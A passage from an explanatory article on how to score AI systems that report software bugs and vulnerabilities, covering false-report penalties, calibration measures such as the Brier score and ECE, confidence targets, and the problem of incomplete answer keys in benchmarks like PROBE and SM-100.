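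Without the penalty multiplier, Theori would have finished second, with 227 points to 220 for Trail of Bits. It lost only 7% of its points, although fewer than a third of its patches were accurate. The multiplier applies to each challenge separately, and Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's failures, like Fuzzing Brain's, came in bursts on one or two challenges. They suspect that the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly, so the low accuracy may have been an engineering fault rather than a deliberate strategy.

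Some teams did plan around the penalty. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse could submit patches for bugs they had not triggered. All three limited the number of these patches and delayed submitting them. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and until its other patches had a good enough record. The three teams still lost a larger share of their points to the multiplier than any of the other four teams. Shellphish, which filtered its patches strictly, lost the least but finished fifth.

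Caution led to a low score in the task of judging the organisers' 13 reports, of which eight were valid and five invalid. Trail of Bits submitted a judgement only when one of its own proofs matched the report. It judged one report, correctly, and scored 1 point. The team 42-b3yond-6ug judged all of them, got ten right and scored 9.7, the highest of any team. The Trail of Bits system stopped working partway through the final, which explains some of the gap, but the organisers had sent out at least seven of the reports before then.

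Nobody ran the same systems under a harsher or milder penalty, so the results of the final cannot show how much the penalty changed the systems' accuracy.

### Multipliers, deductions and separate measures

A fixed deduction works differently from DARPA's multiplier. With 2 points for a real finding, a deduction of 0.25 for each false one also gives a threshold of 11%, but the threshold stays there whatever happened before. A deduction of 2 puts it at 50%. The table compares the scores of a team with five accurate proofs and a growing number of failures:

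| Failed proofs | Accuracy | Score with DARPA's multiplier | Score with 0.25 off per failure | Score with 2 off per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50% | 9.4 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 15 | 25% | 6.8 | 6.25 | −20 |
| 45 | 10% | 3.4 | −1.25 | −80 |

The multiplier can never push the score below zero, so a system with no points in a challenge can guess wildly without lowering its score. After nine failures, a first success would still earn 0.69 points. A fixed deduction makes a long run of bad guesses score worse than submitting nothing. It also lets a model assess each candidate separately, whereas under the multiplier the right decision depends on the model's accuracy so far, which may not be available to it.

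The Cyber Challenge used something close to a fixed deduction for bundles. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points and an incorrect one lost the points it would have earned, so submitting a bundle raised a team's expected score only if it was more than about 50% likely to be correct. Zhang and colleagues report that teams mostly linked only submissions their systems had produced together, such as a patch and the proof it was written to fix, and that 91 of the 99 bundles were correct. This fits the incentive, but these links were also easy to get right. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles failed because the patch did not work.

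An evaluator can also report false alarms separately and leave the trade-off to the user. Gulamov's *CTFBench* does this for AI systems that audit smart contracts. The detection rate is the share of planted vulnerabilities that the auditor finds in a set of small contracts, each of which has exactly one. The Overreporting Index is the number of false alarms per line of code in a second set of contracts, which have no vulnerabilities. A language model, DeepSeek R1, judges each audit three times, and the benchmark averages the results.

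Gulamov keeps the measures apart because a combined score such as F1 can hide whether an auditor did well through recall or through precision. An auditor that beats another on both measures is better, but otherwise the choice depends on the user. Suppose one auditor finds 90% of vulnerabilities with an index of 0.02, and another finds 60% with an index of 0.002. If those rates held in a codebase of 10,000 lines with ten vulnerabilities, the first would find nine and raise 200 false alarms, while the second would find six and raise 20. The first auditor would therefore raise 60 more false alarms for each additional vulnerability it found, which might be acceptable for a contract that holds a lot of money but unreasonable for a hobby project.

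When detections and false alarms are measured separately, nothing fixes how much a false alarm counts against a found vulnerability, so the auditor has no threshold for deciding what to report. Counting false alarms only on clean contracts has the advantage that an unexpected finding in a flawed contract cannot count against the auditor. False reports on flawed contracts also go uncounted, but an auditor can exploit this only if it can tell flawed contracts from clean ones.

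### Uncertain but important findings

A penalty may lead a model to withhold a finding that it doubts but that would matter greatly if true. If a real bug earns 1 point and a false one loses 2, a model that is 10% sure of a catastrophic flaw scores better on average by not reporting it. Gulamov considers an auditor that reports only when it is almost certain to be a poor one, because the absence of a report from it doesn't assure anyone that the code is safe.

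Important findings also arrive among minor ones. The curl project had 22 vulnerabilities to fix for version 8.23.0, due on 14 October 2026. Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team brought the release forward by a few weeks because one report had revealed a rather significant flaw. The other 21 were less serious. Under a flat penalty, a doubtful report of that flaw would have been worth no more than a doubtful report of any other.

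OpenAI's formula avoids this by making the reward depend on the harm prevented. In the earlier table, a 10% chance of a serious security hole was well worth reporting, while a 10% chance of an ordinary bug was not. The model then has to judge how serious a bug is as well as whether it is real, and OSS Scanner's 45 claimed vulnerabilities suggest that judging severity is a weak point. A model that overrates the severity of its findings will set its reporting threshold too low and report too much, as an overconfident model does.

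A penalty also gives the model a reason to investigate before it reports. Suppose a candidate bug has a 30% chance of being real, and the model can run a test that settles whether it is. With a deduction of 2 points for a false report, reporting without the test is worth 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1 points, and not reporting is worth 0. Running the test and reporting only if the bug is real is worth 0.3. Under recall-only scoring, the candidate is worth 0.3 with or without the test, so the model gains nothing by running it and leaves the checking to the reader. According to SecurityBrief UK, Cloudflare's own process includes this kind of check, with a separate AI agent trying to disprove each finding.

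Testing doesn't help with bugs that are easy to recognise but hard to trigger, and some of those would still go unreported. How many depends on the size of the penalty. At a threshold of 11%, the model with 40 candidates would leave out two real bugs and spare the reader 18 false reports. Raising the threshold to 67% would leave out five more real bugs and avoid only five more false reports, which isn't worthwhile if a missed bug does more harm than a wasted check.

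## The case for scoring stated confidence

Under any of the penalties described so far, the model determines which doubtful findings the reader sees, but readers differ in how many false alarms they will accept. If the model attaches a probability to each finding, each reader can choose a cut-off, and an evaluator can score the probabilities themselves.

Scoring the stated probabilities also exposes errors that a fixed penalty misses because they don't change whether a model reports a finding. Suppose two models make the same kind of finding, which is real 70% of the time, but one states 70% confidence and the other 99%. If a real finding earns 1 point and a false one loses 2, reporting gains points on average when the finding is more than 67% likely to be real. Both models therefore report it and average 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points. Separating them would take a threshold between 70% and 99%,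 which means a deduction between about 2.3 and 99 points. At a deduction of 9, for example, the first model doesn't report the finding and scores 0, while the second reports it and loses 2 points on average.

### The Brier score and calibration error

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule that works at any level of confidence. If a model states probability *q* for a finding, its loss is (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the finding is real and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average loss over all findings, so lower is better. For a finding that is real with probability *p*, the expected loss is

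*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. In the example, the model that states 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, and the model that states 99% has an expected loss of 0.21 + 0.29² ≈ 0.29.

The squaring is essential. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, points out that the absolute difference between *q* and *y* isn't proper, though it seems just as natural a measure. For the same finding, stating 70% would give an expected absolute error of 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so a model scored this way would do best by claiming certainty.

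Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts findings into bins by stated confidence, such as 60–70%, and calculates the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of findings that are real. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of findings in each bin. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) pairs ECE with an overconfidence gap, which is the average confidence minus the overall success rate. The sign of this gap shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average, but overconfidence in some findings can cancel underconfidence in others.

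ECE is not a proper scoring rule. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, a model can push it towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The four models from the earlier example, which had the same 40 candidates but different confidence in them, show the difference:

| Confidence in the three groups | ECE | Brier score | Score with a deduction of 2 |
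|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 0 | 0.13 | 7 |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 95%, 80%, 30% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 60%, 30%, 5% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0 |

The second model has a perfect ECE but the worst Brier score. The fourth ranks its candidates well, and a reader who knew it was underconfident could correct for that. Both models score zero with a fixed deduction of 2. Since the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, an evaluator who wants to know which is causing a poor score should publish ECE and AUROC as well.

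### An average over penalties of every size

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a way of comparing forecasters that includes as special cases all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions, such as reporting or withholding a finding. His work led to the standard interpretation of the Brier score as an average over every possible reporting threshold.

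The calculation is short. For a threshold *t*, let a false report cost *t* and a withheld real finding cost 1 − *t*. On this scale, reporting is worthwhile exactly when the probability of being right is above *t*, so a model with confidence *q* reports at every threshold below *q*. If the finding is false, the model pays *t* at each of those thresholds, and summing over them gives *q*²/2. If the finding is real, the model pays 1 − *t* at each threshold above *q*, which comes to (1 − *q*)²/2. In both cases the total is half the Brier loss. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states the result in this form. (In Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, the factor of one half is missing from the theorem, but this doesn't affect how models rank.)

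The average gives equal weight to equal ranges of the threshold, so small penalties count more. If a real finding earns 1 point, half of the weight goes to penalties below 1 point, a quarter to those between 1 and 3, and a tenth to those above 9.

Some of those thresholds may be irrelevant to the reader. Flores and colleagues discuss the objection, which Assel and others raised in medicine, that the Brier score includes trade-offs no doctor would consider. They answer it by averaging over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. A security team with thresholds in that range would investigate a finding whether the model stated 70% or 99% confidence, so the restricted score would be the same for both. The full Brier score would be different, even though the team would act the same way.

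The Brier score also penalises errors in very small probabilities only slightly. If a model states 0.1% for candidates that are real 1% of the time, the error adds less than 0.0001 to its expected Brier loss, but a reader who checks only candidates above 0.5% would wrongly skip them. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, penalises such errors more heavily. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the logarithmic score's weight at threshold *t* as 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Levinstein argues that the best scoring rule depends on the decisions one expects to face. For bug reports, the evaluator therefore still has to consider the harm of a missed bug and the effort of a wasted check, even when the model states its confidence.

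### Confidence targets

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) proposes a way to test confidence without asking the model for a number. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points. The evaluator chooses the threshold and calculates the penalty that produces it, which is the reporting threshold formula in reverse.

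Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the harm it does in practice, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between problems and users. They would rather state a somewhat arbitrary confidence target openly, as some national exams do with their penalties. One model can then adapt to the stated target and be best at every target. If the target is hidden, neither a cautious model nor a bold one is best overall, because each does well under different penalties.

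Behavioural calibration is a model's ability to answer only when its confidence meets a stated target. An evaluator can check it by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing accuracy and error rates. If a model answers at 75% but declines at 90%, the evaluator can infer roughly how confident it is, without the model having to make an awkward statement such as being 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday. However, the evaluator has to ask each question several times and gets a range instead of a single number.

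Stated targets can also change which techniques look worthwhile to developers. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each of the four leading models answer a question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the technique improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

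### Whether models follow the targets

The four models abstained more as the target rose, though their scores still fell below zero at the higher targets. Models in other tests adjusted much less. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions with various stated penalties for errors, and none of them ever abstained. Some did on harder science questions, but GPT-4o still answered about 79% of the time when an error lost 100 points, a penalty that justifies answering only with at least 99% confidence.

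Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on questions with short factual answers. At a target of 75%, instructing the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the wording affected abstention far more than the target did. Without the instruction, one version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as declining at a low target and answering at a higher one.

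Poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. Moon also gave the models a candidate answer along with the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and larger models may do better.

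If models have useful confidence but don't act on it, the evaluator can ask for the confidence and apply the threshold separately. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) supports this approach. As the stated penalty rose, the models' confidence and its calibration stayed about the same, but the models failed at deciding when to abstain. However, Moon converted models' judgements of their own answers into probabilities using one set of trivia questions, and found that applying a 75% threshold to another set scored worse than giving the models the option to abstain. A conversion that works on one kind of question may need to be redone for another.

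Models may also have their own confidence threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o, when given no threshold, abstains half the time at 77% confidence. An instruction to use a threshold of 50% or 90% has to override that default.

Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims to present the first single model that successfully adapts to different targets. Its goal is for the share of correct answers to reach the target, which is looser than the rule of Kalai and colleagues. In the 40-candidate example, reporting the best 20 gives a precision of 70% and would meet a target of 67%. Kalai and colleagues' rule would exclude ten of those findings because each has only a 50% chance of being real.

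### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the Brier score into the training reward. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence *q* with its answer and subtracts the Brier loss:

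reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)².

A correct answer stated with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a wrong answer given 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers to make its confidence easy to get right. If it honestly states its probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The logarithmic score lacks this guarantee. Used in the same formula, it would give an answer with a 50% chance of being correct an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given 0% confidence.

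They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a separate classifier to predict when that model's answers were right.

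| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR improved calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy, but that baseline is weak. The correctness-only model was wrong 37% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect if its stated confidence were always near 100%. The classifier removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA, and when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, it separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar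 tests, where its confidence remained much more informative than the classifier's.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

The model's error on the unfamiliar tests was still large, with an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model may give high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

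### From single answers to lists of bugs

The studies of confidence targets and RLCR use questions with one answer each. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a longer response as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they note that counting the errors would be natural. Under the first rule, one mistake would make a bug report with 20 findings wrong, so the evaluator has to score each finding separately.

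A model that chooses which findings to list can improve its Brier score without finding more bugs. If the evaluator averages the loss over the list, the model can add findings it knows are false and give them 0% confidence. Ten findings with a calibrated confidence of 70% have an average loss of 0.21, and adding 90 false ones at 0% reduces it to 0.02. If the evaluator adds up the losses instead, an empty list gets a perfect score.

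One solution is to score every missed bug as if the model had reported it with 0% confidence, which gives a loss of 1. Reporting a candidate at its true probability *p* of being real then lowers the expected loss from *p* to *p*(1 − *p*), a reduction of *p*². Applying RLCR's reward to each finding creates the same incentive. The model does best by stating its true confidence, but it still gains by reporting all 40 candidates, since *p*² is positive for any candidate that has a chance of being real.

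That may be acceptable if the reader can sort the list by confidence and stop anywhere. Otherwise the evaluator can deduct a small amount from the score for each finding, real or false, to account for the reader's time. With a deduction of 0.05, reporting a finding raises the expected score only when *p*² is above 0.05, or *p* is above 22%. The deduction doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so misstating it still doesn't improve the model's expected score.

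The evaluator also has to define what the probability refers to. Nearly all of OSS Scanner's findings in curl were real bugs, but few were vulnerabilities. A model that stated 90% for each finding would be almost perfectly calibrated if the probability refers to bugs, but far too confident if it refers to vulnerabilities. Errors in the answer key cause a similar problem, because a model loses points for being rightly confident in a bug that the key omits.

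Finally, stated confidence has to stay accurate on new code. Suppose a suspicious pattern is a real bug half the time in the practice programs used for training, but only one time in 20 in mature software. A model that learned to give 50% confidence would be badly overconfident on the mature code unless it adjusted for the difference. RLCR's errors on unfamiliar questions make this a serious concern. Findings in one program are also often related. Ten findings that depend on the same misreading of a function will all be false, so an evaluator needs findings from many programs to measure calibration reliably.

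### Confidence in vulnerability findings

Few studies directly measure how well models' confidence matches the truth of their bug reports, so the closest figures come from related tasks. *RuleForge* (2026) describes a system that generates rules for detecting web vulnerabilities and has a language model estimate its confidence in each rule. Among other questions, the model answers how likely the rule is to target something that merely accompanies the vulnerability. On 100 rules checked against real web traffic, the confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.17.

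*RuleForge* calls this relatively good. An AUROC of 0.75 is useful for deciding what to check first, but the ECE is harder to interpret with only 100 rules. If they fell evenly into ten bins, even perfectly calibrated scores would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. The explanations behind the scores were less reliable, since the model's reasoning matched a human's for six of the nine rules people examined.

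*ObliVul* (2026) tests a system that gives each function in a program a risk score. The raw scores generally matched the actual proportion of vulnerable functions, and a standard correction changed them only slightly. Error rates also generally rose as confidence fell. These results are encouraging, but the system scores every function in a fixed set. A model that writes its own list of bugs also has to decide what to claim, and neither result measures how good such a model's confidence is.

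### Uber's comment filter

Uber uses confidence scores to filter comments from an AI code reviewer. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes the system, in which one prompt generates comments and a second gives each a confidence score. The system drops comments below a threshold, merges those that overlap, and suppresses categories that developers have rarely found useful. The thresholds vary by programming language, comment category, and which of three assistants wrote the comment. One assistant looks for ordinary bugs, another for security flaws, and the third for breaches of Uber's coding conventions. Uber adjusts the thresholds using developers' ratings and tests on code with known problems.

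This kind of filter works without calibrated confidence, as long as the scores rank comments well within each group. If comments scored 0.8 are right 60% of the time in one language and 90% in another, Uber can set a different threshold for each language. But a reader who saw "80%" beside a comment would be misled in both.

In Uber's tests, the combination with the highest F1 used Claude 4 Sonnet to write comments and OpenAI's o4-mini-high to grade them. Roy Choudhary and colleagues report that engineers who rate the comments mark 75% of them as useful, and that developers address about 65%. The team did not publish an ECE or a Brier score, so the results show that the whole system produces comments developers value, but not how much the confidence scores contribute.

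The 65% also depends on how consistently the system repeats its comments. Uber runs it five more times on the finished code and counts a comment as addressed if no similar comment appears. If a false alarm had a 20% chance of recurring in each run, it would be absent from all five about a third of the time, and Uber would count it as addressed even if the developer had ignored it. Developers' ratings don't cover comments that the filter removed. Only the tests on code with known problems can reveal that a threshold is hiding real bugs.

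## How a report is judged to be false

The penalties and confidence scores described so far depend on the evaluator knowing which findings are false, but hardly anyone has a complete list of the bugs in a real program. Evaluators can instead match each finding to an answer key of known bugs, have people or models review it, or require a proof of concept and run it. All three methods misjudge some findings, and when false reports carry a penalty, those mistakes change what a model should report to score well.

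### Incomplete answer keys

A finding that matches nothing in the answer key may be false, or it may be a real bug that the key omits. Suppose a model reports 100 findings and 20 of them match. If half of the other 80 are real, the model's true precision is 60%, but the evaluator measures 20%. If each real finding adds 1 point and each false one subtracts 1, the model should score 60 − 40 = 20 points but instead scores 20 − 80 = −60.

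A model that expects this kind of scoring should report less. Let *k* be the share of real bugs that the key contains, and assume that every real bug is equally likely to be in it. A finding with probability *p* of being real then has only a probability *k* × *p* of matching. If a match earns *g* points and anything else costs *c*, reporting the finding brings an expected

*k* × *p* × *g* − (1 − *k* × *p*) × *c*

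points, which is above zero when

*p* > *c* / (*k* × (*g* + *c*)).

This is the usual reporting threshold divided by *k*. If the key holds half the real bugs and an error loses as many points as a hit gains, the threshold is 0.5 / 0.5, or 100%. Even reporting a bug that is certain to be real has an expected score of zero, because it gains a point half the time and loses one the other half. Reporting anything less certain lowers the expected score, so a perfectly calibrated model does best by reporting nothing.

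With 1 point for a match, the thresholds are:

| Cost of an unmatched finding | Complete key | Key with 75% of the bugs | Key with 50% | Key with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 44% | 67% | never report |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | never report | never report |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | never report | never report |
| 9 | 90% | never report | never report | never report |

An evaluator who knew *k* could restore the intended threshold with a smaller penalty. If the threshold is 50% and the key lists half the bugs, the right penalty is a third of a point. But evaluators rarely know *k*, and keys usually cover some kinds of bug much better than others, so a single correction would still be too harsh on the kinds the key covers poorly.

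An incomplete answer key is still a problem when the model is asked to state its confidence. If a calibrated model is 80% confident in each of its findings and the key lists only half of the real bugs, about 40% of the findings would match the key, and the model would look badly overconfident. It would get its best expected Brier score by stating 40%, the chance that the bug is in the key.

Evaluators often count every finding that doesn't match a listed bug as false. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used a language model to plant 150 errors in 30 test items, and counted a false positive when a reviewer correctly identified a defect that was there before the planting. Nethermind, which sells an AI auditor for smart contracts, says it is "structurally impossible" to calculate a false-positive rate from EVMbench, because the benchmark covers only a selection of the vulnerabilities in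 each project. Yet Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* counts every unmatched finding as a false positive in order to report precision and F1.

In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026), about a quarter of the tool's reports matched no file that the benchmark labels as vulnerable. The paper attributes these reports to both missing labels and over-reporting, so the tool's precision in identifying vulnerable files could be anywhere from about 75% to 100%.

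### PROBE

*PROBE*, published in October 2026, measures how misleading an incomplete key can be. It took snapshots of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects from 1 January 2025, then collected the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Language models sorted through 13,254 commits (recorded changes to the code) and identified 4,296 that fixed bugs. Discarding bugs introduced after the snapshot and merging duplicates left a key of 2,457 bugs.

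The matching itself is accurate. The team tested its two-step method, a similarity filter followed by a language model, on 17,177 pairs of findings that included 67 expert-confirmed matches. The filter removed 97.3% of the pairs and kept all 67 matches. Over five runs, the model found 65 or 66 of the 67 and wrongly accepted at most one other pair. For EVMbench, Peng and colleagues reported that the matching model was 99.2% accurate.

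Ten models then searched the projects. Two of them found under 1% of the known bugs when asked to audit a whole project in one session, so the team divided the code into 740 small groups of files and ran a separate session on each. Recall rose about tenfold, but the best run found only 20.8% of the known bugs, and no run had a precision above 8.1%.

To find out whether the other findings were false, the team had a panel of models judge 100 findings from each of nine models. Two judges examined each finding. If they disagreed, two stronger judges examined it, and if those also disagreed, the finding stayed undecided. Judges had to try to write a proof of concept that reached the bug through the program's public interface. They also had to reject findings that described intended behaviour or relied on inputs the project doesn't claim to support. The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that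 matched the key and 84% of those that didn't.

| Model | Findings | Recall | Precision against the key | Confirmed by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,093 | 9.1% | 7.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 89% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 6,029 | 15.8% | 7.0% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6,675 | 16.9% | 6.7% | 95% |
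| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,867 | 9.8% | 6.4% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 64% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | 71% |

The last column leaves out undecided findings. With a deduction of 2 per false report, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 would score almost the same against the key, at −179 and −183 per 100 findings, but about 85 and −8 on the panel's verdicts. An evaluator who relied on the key would therefore miss nearly all of the difference between GPT-5.4, whose reports are mostly sound, and Claude Sonnet 5, which is wrong a third of the time.

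If 7% of findings match the key and 85% are real, the key contains about 8% of the real bugs that these models find. By the formula above, a model would score best by reporting nothing if the deduction were larger than about 0.09 points.

The panel was probably too generous. One author graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The panel confirmed all 103, but also nine of the rejected findings and 35 of the unsure ones. By the author's grades, between 57% and 81% of the sample is real, depending on how many of the unsure findings are, while the panel confirmed 82%. Even 57% is about eight times the precision measured against the key.

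The agents' prompt also told them to "optimize for recall" and to include speculative bugs, since a later check would remove the false ones. In the single-session test, which used a plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna reported only 65 findings, and 32% matched the key. *PROBE* therefore measures how often models are right when nobody asks them to be selective, and doesn't measure what they would withhold under a penalty.

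### Real bugs that nobody fixes

A maintainer might still object that a bug nobody fixes is effectively a false alarm. *PROBE* estimates from the pace of past fixes that maintainers would repair between 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. A tool that reported exactly those bugs would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%, because the key covers just 18 months. If a finding counts as real only when maintainers would fix it within ten years, the same projection puts the agents' precision at 21% to 27%.

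The same lists therefore have a precision of about 7%, 24% or 85%, depending on whether "real" means fixed within 18 months, fixed within ten years, or confirmed by the panel. The 24% figure depends on an extrapolation. The three curves the team fitted to the data agree fairly well for the first five years, but their estimates of how many bugs maintainers would eventually fix range from 13,000 to 748,000.

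Maintainers also fix different kinds of bugs than the agents report. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that handles only some of the supported inputs makes up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. A single correction for the size of the key would fail because the key contains a different share of the real bugs of each kind. A penalty based on this key would discourage arithmetic findings more than missing-input findings, even if the model were equally sure of both.

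### Errors in the key

Answer keys also contain bugs that aren't real. *PROBE* had a model and a person check its key. The model rejected 8.5% of the entries, and the person rejected 12 from a sample of 100. They mostly rejected different entries, so *PROBE* kept every entry.

OpenZeppelin examined the EVMbench entries from audits after August 2025, which the tested models were least likely to have seen in training. It judged four of the high-severity vulnerabilities invalid, all in contracts from one project, Tempo. One supposed attack relies on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to an enormous number, but the contract uses a version of its programming language that cancels the transaction when this happens. In another, an attacker supposedly collects a refund twice by cancelling an order twice, but the first cancellation erases the field that the second one needs.

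OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tool, so it has an interest in showing that the benchmark needs expert review. But its objections are specific enough for others to check against the code. If it is right, a model gains recall by repeating the auditors' mistakes and loses recall by correctly not reporting them. If 2 points were deducted for each false report, a model that reported all four disputed bugs would gain 4 points when it should lose 8.

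A finding can also match a valid entry and still be wrong about the bug. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined the explanations that models gave when they correctly rejected faulty programs. On one set of programs, GPT-4o described the right symptom, such as incorrect output, 98% of the time but named the right type of bug only 59% of the time. A grader who compared only symptoms would accept nearly all of these explanations, while one who checked the type of bug would reject about two in five.

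### Review by people

Reviewers can assess reported bugs that aren't in a benchmark's answer key. Bismuth, a company that makes coding agents, did this in SM-100, a benchmark of 100 bugs that maintainers of more than 84 public projects had already fixed. In *Agents reported thousands of bugs, how many were real?*, Butler and Gregory (2025) say they gave each agent the part of the project that contained the bug, without telling it what the bug was, and then assessed its reports by hand. A report counted as valid only if the defect had a concrete consequence, such as a crash or lost data. A missing check didn't qualify if every caller already guaranteed safe input.

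| Agent | Valid share of its reports |
|---|---|
| Codex | 45% |
| Bismuth | 25% |
| Claude Code | 16% |
| Devin, Cursor Agent and Cosine | 3–10% |

Bismuth found 10 of the 100 target bugs, and the next best agent found seven. Butler and Gregory were ranking their own product, but their manual review put it behind a competitor on precision.

The three agents in the last row each made roughly 900 to 1,300 reports. At a validity rate of 3% to 10%, each agent made roughly 27 to 130 valid reports, of which at most seven could be target bugs. Matching reports to the key would have counted the other valid reports as false. Manual review counted them as valid and still showed that more than nine in ten reports were wrong, which an incomplete key could not have established.

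The agents in SM-100 date from mid-2025, and the panel in *PROBE* confirmed a much larger share of findings from 2026 models. Some of the increase is probably real progress, but the reviewers and rules also differed, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Evaluators use models to judge reports because reviewing thousands by hand is slow. But models may share a bias towards seeing bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 model reviewers on hardware designs and found that they failed mainly by rejecting correct designs, not by missing bugs. A judge with that bias would confirm too many false findings, as the panel in *PROBE* seems to have done.

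### The case for paying only for proof

The security company XBOW uses ordinary software, rather than the models themselves, to decide whether its agents' attacks on web applications worked. Dolan-Gavitt justified this in a 2025 Black Hat conference talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, with an example about rare diseases. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among 10,000 people, the test will usually catch the one who is ill but also flag about 100 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. If vulnerabilities are just as rare, a judge has to be extremely accurate before most of the findings it accepts are real.

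XBOW's search methods make this worse. In a scan of software from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs, its agents attacked each program 100 times for each of up to four kinds of flaw. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of failed attacks would raise up to four false alarms per program, even if the program had no flaws.

An agent that can run commands can still mistake a failed attack for a successful one. One of XBOW's agents concluded that it had broken into a server and read the server's password file, but a quoting mistake in its command had made it read the file on its own machine instead.

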